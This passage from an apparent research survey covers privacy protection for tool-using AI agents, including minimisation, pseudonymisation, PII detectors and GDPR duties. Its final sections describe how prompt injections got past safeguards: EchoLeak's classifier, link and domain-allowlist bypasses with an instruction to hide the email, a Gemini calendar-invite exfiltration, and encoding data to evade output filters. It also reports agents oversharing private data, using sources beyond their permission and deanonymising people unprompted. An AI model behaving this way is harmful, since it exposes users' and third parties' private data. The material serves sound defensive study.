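| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instructions helped a lot, but every model still leaked in some tasks. The leak rates may make weaker agents look safer than they are, since an agent that gives up early has less chance to reveal anything. Most leaks happened when the agent had to write at length, which is a concern for assistants that mainly write emails. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wishlist.

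Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each fact would be acceptable, and concluded that the answers overstate how well agents behave. In their published comparison, however, the scores for agents in action are identical to the task completion rates, which looks like a mistake. With the privacy scores instead, the conclusion seems to hold for GPT-4o mini, which did far worse in action (54.1%) than when asked (89.0%), but not for Llama 3.3, which did slightly better in action (88.2% against 81.7%).

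In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found even more oversharing when they looked at individual tool calls. They gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as asking a manager for a day off. Between 81% and 88% of the calls included at least one private detail that the tool didn't need. All three models told the manager about "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". Privacy instructions cut the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

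These models date from 2024, but newer studies still find the problem. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,150 cases, found that agents can complete a task correctly and still send unnecessary private data in their tool calls. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agents also fetch more private data than the request requires. Of the factors tested, the specificity of the request best predicted the excess, presumably because a vague request leaves the agent to guess what it will need.

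### Where the data travels

When the assistant opens the calendar, the entry about chemotherapy goes into the model's context. Unless the model runs on the company's own computers, the software sends that context to the model's provider, usually again at every later step, and the provider may keep it. If the assistant mentions the treatment in a tool argument, such as the body of the email, that information also reaches Boris and the companies that carry his mail. The assistant may save a note about the treatment in its memory and use it months later when writing to someone else. Logs kept by the agent, the provider and each tool may hold copies too.

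*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that data can leak at any of these steps, so checking the final answer isn't enough. Checking what the user types isn't enough either. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe an agent's session log in which a routine debugging command had printed an access key. The user never typed the key, but it was in the text sent to the provider on every later turn.

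### Fetching less

The safest option is not to fetch personal data. To move a meeting, an assistant only needs to know when the user is busy, so a calendar tool that returns free and busy times without titles would be enough. If the assistant needs the contents of a record, the tool can return only the relevant fields, such as a contact's work address without the home address and birthday.

Software can also filter the data before the model sees it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that write short programs to call their tools instead of calling them directly. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) If the user wants to check pending orders in a 10,000-row spreadsheet, the program can pick out those orders and show the model only five. The other rows stay in the environment where the program runs.

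Fixed fields and filters work for requests the designer has anticipated. For other requests, something has to judge what the task needs, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, had an early answer, which was to make the decision before the agent has any contact with the outside party. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and all the user's data and selects what may be relevant. A second model talks to the outside party and has only that selection:

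```
selected = minimiser(task, all user data)
reply    = agent(task, outsider's question, selected)
```

The outsider's question never reaches the minimiser. If the user wants a restaurant table, the minimiser might pass only a name and phone number to the second model. The restaurant could invent an emergency to justify asking for the user's medical history. Even if the second model accepted this excuse, it would have no medical history to share. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for something else, the agent can refer the question to the user.

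Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on eight tasks and 20 invented people, each with 26 personal facts. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have kept private. When the outsider asked a single question designed to change the agent's idea of the situation, protection fell to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack.

Those numbers overstate how well this design suits an office assistant, because the tests presented the user's data as a tidy list of facts and assumed that all of it was trustworthy. A minimiser that reads a real mailbox also reads the planted email, whose instructions may lead it to select the contact list. A minimiser could avoid this by choosing folders and fields by name, without reading their contents, but its selection would be less precise.

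Whether the limit is enforced or merely requested also matters. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents missing information they need tend to look for it in more sensitive sources that they can open but don't have permission to use. A malicious website can then get the agent to disclose what it has gathered. Instructing agents to use as little data as possible only partly prevented this, and they completed fewer tasks. *GapLeak* also applies this criticism to AirGapAgent, which seems unfair because AirGapAgent's second model can't reach the rest of the data without the user's approval.

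SelfAudit, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the model's own judgement. The model must justify each tool call from the user's request, and calls without a good justification are dropped before they run. This cut unnecessary access to private data by 43%.

### Trimming each tool call

ToolMinimize works one step later, after the model has written a tool call and before the tool receives it. It looks for private details in the call's arguments, then uses the tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs, to determine which of those details the tool needs. It deletes the rest or makes them vaguer, for example by replacing a street address with a city.

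Li and Xu measure the exposure from a call with a privacy cost:

privacy cost = sum over all private items found of (S × E × N)

S is the sensitivity of the item, from 1 for a vague hint to 4 for a health condition or bank account. E is lower the more the user can trust whoever runs the tool. It is 0.2 for software on the user's device, 0.5 for the same provider's servers, 0.8 for an outside company with a data protection contract and 1 for one without. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does, so necessary data carries no penalty.

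In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address. The name has a sensitivity of 4 because it suggests a diagnosis, while the street address and the postcode have 3 each. The service has no contract and needs only the city, so the cost is (4 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) = 10. After ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", the cost is zero.

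Across 90 scenarios, ToolMinimize cut the average cost by 71.1% using schemas alone, and by 90.9% when GPT-4o also judged whether the task needed each item. The difference matters a great deal for the office assistant. An email tool needs a body, so the schema-only version treats everything in the body as necessary, gives it a cost of zero and leaves in the mention of chemotherapy. With GPT-4o judging each item, all 14 email calls reached a 100% reduction. That figure may be partly circular, because GPT-4o's judgement seems to decide both which items count towards the cost and which ones get deleted. The extra check takes about 800 milliseconds per call, compared with about two for the schema-only version.

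The score counts only the private details that the software finds, so a detail it misses is shared without adding to the score. The score is also a poor guide to how harmful any one call is. Three language models rated the calls for harm, and their ratings had essentially no correlation with the score, even after GPT-4o had judged each item. Li and Xu point out that the three models rated nearly everything as serious, and that they designed the score to rank methods. The ranking stayed the same under 110 changes to the weights.

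ToolMinimize is not designed to address prompt injection, and it would probably do little against an attacker who can make data theft look like part of the task.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Sometimes the agent has to handle a record that contains personal data it doesn't need. Redaction removes the data for good, which is fine for a summary but not if a later step needs the missing value. For example, an assistant that sees "[REDACTED]" instead of Anna's address can't write to her. Pseudonymisation replaces the data with placeholders and keeps a table that maps them back to the real values.

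Suppose Anna Novak has emailed some figures and the user asks the assistant to thank her. The software between the model and the tools is trusted, and handles the request like this:

| Step | What the trusted software handles | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email tool returns a message | "From Anna Novak, anna@company.example: the figures are attached" | Nothing yet |
| 2. The software replaces the personal data | PERSON_1 = Anna Novak; EMAIL_1 = anna@company.example | "From PERSON_1, EMAIL_1: the figures are attached" |
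| 3. The model proposes a tool call | It checks that the tool is approved and may receive these values | send_email(to = EMAIL_1, body = "Thank you, PERSON_1") |
| 4. The software restores the values and runs the call | send_email(to = anna@company.example, body = "Thank you, Anna Novak") | Nothing new |
| 5. The tool confirms | "Sent to anna@company.example" | "Sent to EMAIL_1" |

Anthropic describes the same arrangement for copying customers' details from a spreadsheet into a sales system without passing the real names and addresses through the model.

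Tool results can bring masked private values back into an agent's context, so the results need masking too. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, compared one-way masking with a system that restores values for local tools and masks the results again. On a shopping task, one-way masking still exposed private values through tool results in up to 22.7% of trials.

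Restoring the values made the agent useful. On questions about hospital records, one version of the system answered 84.2% correctly with restoration and 4.8% without it. The score also fell from 84.2% to 52.3% when the software replaced whole fields instead of just the private words inside them, because the model lost the surrounding structure it needed to write a valid query.

Xia and Park found something similar with file paths. Their system, SlotGuard, turns "/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf" into "[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf", which still shows the model that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. On 200 artificial tasks with four models, agents completed 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard but only 2.5% when generic labels replaced the private values. The tasks depended heavily on paths and file types, so generic labels would probably do less damage to ordinary emails.

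The software also has to recognise the same value in different forms. The user will probably write "Anna", while the email says "Anna Novak" and her address contains "anna". In one test, no planted access keys or passwords leaked when SlotGuard linked such variants, but 23.5% leaked without that part of the software, because some were split up or embedded in other text.

### When the task depends on the hidden value

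A model that sees placeholders instead of personal data can thank PERSON_1 without knowing who she is, but it can't tell whether EMAIL_1 belongs to the company or to a stranger, or sort the hidden names alphabetically. Trusted software could do some of this work by sorting the names itself, or by labelling the address "EMAIL_1 (inside the company)", which reveals a little information to make the placeholder useful.

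Dates are often difficult to hide because the model may need to calculate with them. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) shifts each date by a secret number of days, then shifts the model's answer back. If the shift is 100 days, 3 March becomes 11 June. The model adds two weeks and answers 25 June, which the software converts to the correct date, 17 March. But the shift also changes the day of the week unless it is a multiple of seven, so the model might schedule a meeting on a Sunday.

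Some tasks need the sensitive value itself. In ToolMinimize's tests against imitation services, 16 of 20 rewritten requests gave equivalent results. The other four asked for directions, and the software had removed a hospital address. A placeholder would not have worked either, because the maps service needs the real address to give directions.

The model can also damage the placeholders. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the private table and passes further checks, so any placeholder the model has altered or invented stays in the text. This is safe, but Boris may get an email addressed to "PERSON_01". *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) therefore measures how many placeholders are still intact after a model has processed the text, as well as how much personal data the software finds.

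Even when every private value is replaced, the remaining text may identify someone. "PERSON_1, our only cardiologist in Gdańsk" identifies one person to anyone who knows the office. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) gave an attacking model texts with the private value removed and asked it to pick that value from four options of the same kind. The model was right about 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This shows that the context often reveals the missing value, but not that an attacker could identify 64% of people, because choosing from four options is much easier than naming someone without any options.

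### What leaks if an attacker chooses where the value goes

Placeholders hide data from the model, but restoring them in the wrong place can expose the data to an attacker. Suppose the planted email gets the assistant to open a web address on the attacker's site with Anna's email address at the end. The model has only the placeholder EMAIL_1, so that is all it can put in the web address. But if the trusted software restores placeholders in every tool call, it will replace EMAIL_1 with her real email address before making the request, and the attacker's site will receive it.

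The software therefore needs a rule about where it may restore each value. An example policy for the open-source library *mcp-pvp* allows the library to restore an email address only in the "to" field of the email tool. Ready Tensor's *Securing AI Agent Pipelines* explains that the library refuses everything its policy doesn't explicitly allow. Under this rule, an attacker who got the assistant to send out the contact list would receive a message full of placeholders. The rule wouldn't stop the assistant from sending spam to every contact, though, because those addresses would be in the permitted field.

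Passwords need stricter rules. *Sensitive Data*, from the documentation for the browser agent Browser Use, describes tying a password to a particular website. The model sees only a placeholder. The software types the real password, and refuses if it can't establish which site will receive it. The developers also advise turning off the agent's vision, because a screenshot could show the model the password. *CapSeal* (2026) goes further by having a separate program, a broker, make the whole request. The agent specifies the action, and the broker adds the secret and sends the request only to permitted destinations.

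A rule about fields or websites isn't specific enough for much office work. If the user asks the assistant to send Anna's phone number to Boris, the assistant has to put it in the body of an email. But a rule that allows phone numbers in all emails would also let the assistant send Anna's number to an attacker. The permission needs to be limited to this piece of data and this recipient.

### GAAP: permission for each item and recipient

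*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) proposes an execution environment called GAAP, short for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy. GAAP runs on the user's side, between the model and the tools, and stores private data under names such as "passport number". The model sees the names but not the values.

When the user asks to check in for a flight, the model writes a plan in a simple programming language. GAAP runs the plan, fetches the passport number when the plan calls for it, and labels the value with its name. The label follows the value through every later step, much as labels do in FIDES. Before each tool call, GAAP works out who will receive what and applies one rule:

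allow the call only if, for every private item d in it and every recipient r, the user has permitted (d, r)

If the user has never decided about a pair, GAAP prompts them and can save the answer. It also logs what it has disclosed, so the log shows that the airline has the passport number. If the user later wants to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it might contain that number and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive it.

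The model's provider also counts as a recipient, so an assistant that summarises mail needs permission to show the mail to the model. GAAP therefore lets the user control what the provider sees, but it can't hide from the provider what the model has to read.

Stanley and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything the model writes and may also run some of the services it uses. GAAP guarantees that such an attacker learns no private data except what the user has allowed to go to the model's provider or to those services. It doesn't need to recognise injections or decide which emails to trust. This is an unusually strong guarantee, but it has conditions:

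- The user must not type private data into the request. Someone who wants to know whether they can vote should write "given my age" and let GAAP look it up.
- The descriptions of the tools must be accurate, because GAAP relies on them to know that sending an email reveals its contents to the recipient. Stanley and colleagues suggest that volunteers could write and check these in public.
- The user must answer the permission questions sensibly.

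GAAP also protects only confidentiality, so a hijacked assistant could still delete a file or put false statements in an email, as long as it disclosed nothing without permission.

The researchers tried seven injection attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against GAAP, while all seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an undefended agent. Five sometimes got past a second model that judged each tool call, and five got past Conseca, which enforces policies written by an isolated model. The result for GAAP mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The researchers used predefined permissions to answer most of its questions, so the test provides little evidence about users who click "yes" without reading.

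The agent completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with GAAP as without it, and 10% fewer on AgentDyn. In both tests, the researchers assumed the user approved every disclosure. Across the two benchmarks, the agent cost 2.9 times as much to run with GAAP, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP showed the user 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save earlier answers. But 80 of those tasks were variations on the other 20, which made saved answers unusually useful. Someone who writes to new people every day would face more questions, and so more approval fatigue.

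### What the GDPR requires

In the European Union, minimising personal data is also a legal duty. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It limits how long an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people.

Article 25 applies these principles to the design of systems. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the office assistant, this is usually the company that deploys it. The company must take suitable technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, both when it chooses the system and while it uses it. Which measures are suitable depends on the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. By default, the company must also process only the data necessary for each specific purpose.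 This rule covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores them and who can see them.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) applied these duties to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). Britain's regulator had already published a similar analysis, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The AEPD calls for agents that collect "only the data strictly necessary" and protect that data at every stage, including in memory. It warns that broad access to email and contact lists can expose people who have nothing to do with the task. Anna, for example, never agreed to let the assistant read her messages, and the GDPR protects her data as well as the user's.

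The guidance suggests cataloguing the company's data, filtering what reaches the agent and checking the arguments of tool calls. For memory, it suggests keeping separate stores for separate purposes, setting strict deletion dates and turning memory off where the agent doesn't need it. It also adopts the Rule of Two, but only as a minimum, because the rule is mainly about security. An assistant that satisfies it can still breach the GDPR, for example by telling one person about another's chemotherapy.

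Placeholders help a company comply with data protection law, but the law still applies to the data. According to a notice republished by Europrivacy, guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, present pseudonymisation as a way to help meet Articles 5 and 25 of the GDPR. A company that keeps the table linking PERSON_1 to Anna still holds personal data about her. It also can't use permission prompts to pass the whole duty on to its staff, since AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user among the threats.

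Neither article sets a numerical limit or requires a particular architecture, so a company has to justify its own choices. A calendar tool that returns only free and busy times is easier to justify than one that lets the assistant read every entry, even if the system prompt includes an instruction to be discreet.

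## How reliable are the tools that find and mask personal data?

The office assistant's software can replace Anna Novak's name with a placeholder only if it recognises "Anna Novak" as a name. Detectors are good at finding items with a fixed format, such as email addresses. They are worse at finding names and street addresses, and they mostly miss details that identify someone only in combination, such as a job and the year the person started it. They also offer little protection against an attacker who can get the data rewritten before a filter checks it.

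### Three kinds of detector

A pattern describes the format of an item. The pattern for an email address might match letters or digits, an @ sign and a domain. Patterns can also use nearby text. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one that masks a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that years of employment stay in a résumé. Patterns are fast and easy to audit, but names have no fixed format for a pattern to match. A pattern that masked any two capitalised words would also hide job titles and company names.

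Entity models learn to label names, places and organisations from text that is already labelled. They use the surrounding words, so they can find a name they have never seen, but they also make odd mistakes. The model that Yashwant and colleagues used, from the software library spaCy, labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines an entity model with patterns and checks, such as whether the digits of an account number add up correctly.

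The third kind is a large language model given a written description of what to hide. It is the most flexible, because a company can change the description without retraining the model. It is also the slowest, and using it usually means sending the unmasked text to a provider, which is often what masking was meant to avoid.

Two measures describe how well a detector works:

recall = items correctly marked / all items that should be marked

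precision = items correctly marked / all items marked

Suppose an email contains ten personal items, and a detector marks 12 stretches of text, nine of them correctly. Its recall is 90% (nine of the ten items) and its precision is 75% (nine of the 12 marks). Low recall leaks personal data, while low precision hides information the assistant needs. Many tests combine the two into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 82% here. F1 weights both errors equally, although they are rarely equally bad for privacy.

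### Patterns, Presidio and hybrids

In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 artificial résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. In every design, the software already had the applicant's name and searched for it directly.

| Design | Personal items caught | Median time per résumé | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
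| Presidio for names, patterns for most other items | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| spaCy for names, patterns for everything else | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

The speed figures are a good reason to use an entity model, since even Presidio added only 0.41% to a typical language model call of 9,120 milliseconds. Start-up time matters only for software that restarts often.

The perfect recall is much less informative. The patterns missed only the referee's name on each résumé, 100 items in all, and the résumés used just five different referee names. For the two hybrids, 100% recall therefore means that the entity model could find five names in a fixed layout. Yashwant and colleagues warn that the figure applies only to their résumés, and they expect all the designs to miss some items in real text.

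*PerceptFence* (2026) describes a harder test, on text that software had extracted from screenshots. Presidio masked 73.3% of people's names and 58.1% of all the sensitive items, which included passwords and access keys. A pattern-matching tool masked 91.8% of all the items but only 49.2% of the names. It missed nine of 26 private keys because the text-extraction software had turned the hyphens around them into long dashes.

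### How Privacy Filter labels text

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding personal data, in April 2026. It looks for eight categories of data: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the text doesn't have to leave the user's machine.

OpenAI converted a language model that predicts the next token into one that labels every token in a single pass, using the text on both sides. For each token, the model scores 33 possible labels. One means "not personal data". Each of the other 32 combines one of the eight categories with the token's position in an item: beginning, inside, end or the whole item. If each word were one token, the right labels for "Anna Novak called" would be "person, beginning", "person, end" and "not personal data".

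A decoder picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, because choosing the best label for each token separately could mark the end of a name without marking its start. This produces spans, which are continuous stretches of text with one category each. Other software then deletes the spans, replaces them with placeholders or sends them to a person for review.

The decoder also has a setting that trades precision for recall. Designers can make the decoder more likely to start and continue a span, which catches more personal data but also masks more harmless text. In the example OpenAI published with the model, Privacy Filter masks too much by hiding a product's launch date in a business email. An assistant that saw only the masked version couldn't put the launch in the calendar.

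### Privacy Filter's results depend heavily on the test

The model card, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, reissued in August with the same figures, reports both excellent and poor results:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, an artificial benchmark in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 74.7% | 96.5% |
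| Short English texts, with a clue before the item | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| The same, with the clue after the item | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| The same, with no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |
| Artificial text in Portuguese | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Artificial text in Hausa | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| Disguised: "at" and "dot" instead of symbols | 56.1% | 97.6% |
| Disguised: digits written as words | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Disguised: unusual spacing | 69.9% | 63.1% |

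The model found 91.9% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home landline number" came before them, but only 31.8% without any clue. It missed more than half of street addresses even with a clue. This reliance on clues could be a problem for an agent, because tools often return lists of values with few words around them. The model also did worse when the clue was far from the value, such as when a user gave an account number a code name and revealed the number much later.

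De Bourcy and colleagues present the model as one layer among several, "not as an anonymization or compliance guarantee", and recommend that companies first test it on their own kind of text. That seems wise, because an outside test got quite different results. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 datasets without further training and found an F1 of 85.5% on PII-Masking-300k, compared with OpenAI's 96.0%. Part of the gap comes from different scoring methods. Uppala required the exact boundaries of each item, and OpenAI's own figure falls to 92.6% when it counts whole items instead of tokens.

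On artificial medical questions, Privacy Filter's F1 was only 46.4%, compared with 27.3% for Presidio and 70.2% for GPT-4o when prompted to list all personal data. But the dataset counts only information about the person asking the question, so a detector that also marks a doctor's name loses points. OpenAI found that training Privacy Filter on a tenth of this dataset raised its F1 from 54.5% to 96.2%. Some of that improvement must come from learning what the dataset counts as personal. A company with its own rules would also have to teach them to the model.

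Uppala advises against using OpenAI's Privacy Filter for non-Latin scripts, because its F1 for names was about 3% in Ukrainian and 4% in Farsi. This evidence is weak because the names came from encyclopaedia-style text and OpenAI trained the model to leave public figures visible, so it may have left some of them unmasked by design. The model also scored 7% in Portuguese on the same test, so the script can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI reports an F1 of 89.5% for Russian and 87.8% for Arabic, but it used artificial text resembling the benchmark on which the model does best. An office that works in Ukrainian can't rely on either set of results.

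### RedactionBench: longer and more realistic documents

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models in June on 200 documents, including tax forms, medical notes, emails and server logs. About half were based on real documents, with invented personal details filled in. The researchers labelled some items as mandatory, which should always be masked, and others as contextual, which may or may not need masking depending on the situation. A sales figure, for example, may be harmless in a published report but sensitive in an internal memo. This approach follows the theory of contextual integrity.

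Their measure, the R-Score, is roughly:

R-Score = mandatory items masked / (all mandatory items + penalties)

Each item counts equally, whatever its length, and a partly masked item earns partial credit. Masking harmless text lowers the score. Contextual items are usually optional, so a detector can mask them completely or leave them unmasked without affecting its score, but masking only part of one lowers it. Suppose an email has four mandatory items, and a detector masks three completely, half of the fourth, and one harmless word in the middle of a sentence. Its score is 3.5 / (4 + 1), or 0.70.

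Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best result among the small specialised models. The best frontier language models scored 0.71. These models masked the text with their file-editing tools, which worked better than asking them for the personal data. Privacy Filter scored 0.64 on emails but 0.23 on logs, which is worrying because agents leave copies of personal data there.

These scores look much worse than the 96% on PII-Masking-300k, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, since the R-Score punishes some errors more heavily. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also give several reasons why success on artificial benchmarks doesn't carry over:

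- The samples are short. A typical one in the three most popular benchmarks has between three and seven labelled items, compared with 108 in a RedactionBench document.
- Each benchmark has its own list of categories, so a model can do well by learning that list and still miss data that belongs on someone else's.
- Language models invent unconvincing personal data. They reuse the same surnames and produce account numbers with digits in order, which a detector can learn to spot. The researchers removed such patterns from their own documents.

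Eighty-five people also masked parts of the documents. They masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but they masked only 47.7% of the contextual items. Either choice could be right for a contextual item, so the 47.7% doesn't measure errors. Some people hid nearly every contextual item and others hardly any, so no detector could satisfy them all.

On the 48 documents used to compare people with models, the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77 and the best language model scored 0.81. The participants weren't experts, but their score suggests that a person wouldn't necessarily do better than a model that scores well below 1. The benchmark also gives the detector no information about the task or the recipient, which an office assistant would need.

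### What 97% recall means for a whole file

Recall describes the average item, but people usually care about whether anything in a file has leaked. If a detector has recall r and misses items independently, the chance that it catches all n items is:

P(nothing missed) = rⁿ

If misses are independent, a detector with 97% recall has about a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching every item in a file that contains 100. On average, it would miss three. Files with 100 items aren't unusual, judging by RedactionBench. Even a 50% chance of catching them all would require recall of about 99.3%.

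A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again, so real errors are not independent. Suppose the 100 items are ten names that each appear ten times, and the detector either finds a name everywhere or misses it everywhere. The chance of a file with no missed names then rises to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, but each missed name will be visible in ten places.

Placeholders can make a single missed name more revealing. If the software replaces Anna's name with "PERSON_1" throughout a file but misses it in one signature, a reader can work out who PERSON_1 is and identify her in every other sentence that uses the placeholder. The software can reduce this risk by searching for names it already has, such as those in the contact list, as Yashwant and colleagues did with the applicants' names.

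### Identifying people from what the detector leaves

Even a detector that catches every item it is built to find leaves clues such as "our only cardiologist in Gdańsk", and a language model with web search can combine several of them to identify the person.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured this risk with 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The study removed direct identifiers and asked language models, most of them with web search, to name each person. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching, from what they had learned in training.

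Wen and Li then ran Presidio on 143 of the interviews. The average success rate across 12 model set-ups fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of cases. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters, because the identifying details were mostly in ordinary phrases about a person's role, projects and dates.

The 85.3% figure comes from 143 interviews that Wen and Li chose from those at least one model had already solved, and everyone in them had a public profile, so it is not an estimate for ordinary people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an agent correctly identified 67% of 338 users of the forum Hacker News after the researchers had removed direct identifiers, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. These users were also easier to find than most, because they had all linked to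 their LinkedIn profiles. The low cost probably applies more generally, at $1 to $4 per person for work that could take an investigator hours.

An agent may also identify people even when no attacker is involved. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks, without being asked. An AI office assistant with web access could do the same while researching a complaint in which personal data has been masked.

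Better masking is possible, but it removes more of the text. Wen and Li trained a small model to find identifying phrases, using the searches that had led attackers to the right person. Masking those phrases cut the attackers' average success rate to 35.1% and removed 2.64% of the characters. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would be worse than missing ones for an assistant that has to answer the email.

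### Getting data past an output filter

An attacker can also disguise data on purpose. Suppose the planted email has hijacked the office assistant, and a filter checks every outgoing message for phone numbers and passwords. The attacker can tell the assistant to disguise the data before sending it, for example by reversing it or using another encoding. The filter doesn't recognise the altered data, and the attacker restores the original.

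*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested this on an agent running on GPT-4o. Attacks of this kind leaked a secret in 56.7% of trials with no filter and in 50.0% with a filter that looked for the exact secret. A second filter decoded messages before checking them. It stopped the encodings it was built for, but one common encoding that its designers had left out got through every time.

Adding more decoders helps only up to a point. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a leak detector that can undo several simple encodings but still can't catch data that has been encrypted, compressed or reworded. Rewording needs no technical skill. A hijacked assistant could write that the user "spends Thursdays on the oncology ward" without using "chemotherapy" or any other word on a detector's list. Tests of detectors often leave such attacks out. *Hardening x402* (2026), which describes a personal-data filter for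 payments made by agents, acknowledges that its test text contained no deliberate attempts to hide anything.

An output filter is therefore useful mainly against accidental leaks. To stop deliberate ones, *The Framing Gap* recommends tracking the secret itself, as the labels in FIDES and GAAP do, so that the protection works however the secret is encoded. Masking data before the model reads it also helps, but only for the items the detector catches.

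## Which protections failed in attacks on deployed agents?

Researchers have got commercial assistants to leak emails, calendars and support tickets, often by sending them only text. Most of these products already had some defence, but either a detector let through malicious text that read like ordinary business, or a strict rule blocked one route for data to leave and left a similar one open. In nearly every well-documented case, the researchers told the developer before they published. The cases are therefore better evidence of which protections were weak than of how often criminals exploit the weaknesses.

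### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that one email to an employee could get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could read every email and file that the employee could. It couldn't send email by itself, so the attack needed another way out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it got past each safeguard:

1. Microsoft had a classifier for detecting injections. The email was phrased as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
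2. When the employee later asked about something sensitive, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Following the email, it put the private data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed an alternative format that lists the address separately from the link text.
3. A link leaks nothing until someone clicks it. The attack used an image instead, because the application loads images automatically.
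4. The application loaded images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

The list of approved domains was a deterministic control, and it failed because one approved service forwarded requests to unapproved domains. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not relying on lists of trusted websites. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside emails, which is a form of spotlighting. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, attackers would probably have bypassed that before long. Refusing to load any outside image, directly or through another service, would have stopped the automatic leak more reliably.

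Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it affected a real product. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

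### The Gemini calendar invitation

In an attack on Google's Gemini that The Hacker News reported in January 2026, the attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation, summarised that day's meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, but gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read about the user's private meetings.

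The attack used no link, image or email, so a URL check such as Safe Url would have had nothing to inspect. The calendar alone provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and, through a new event, a way to send the data out.

Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Google's separate model for detecting malicious prompts missed the instructions in a calendar invite because they looked harmless. Miggo, which found the flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* that a user could plausibly have made the same request, and that it became harmful only because of what Gemini's tools could do.

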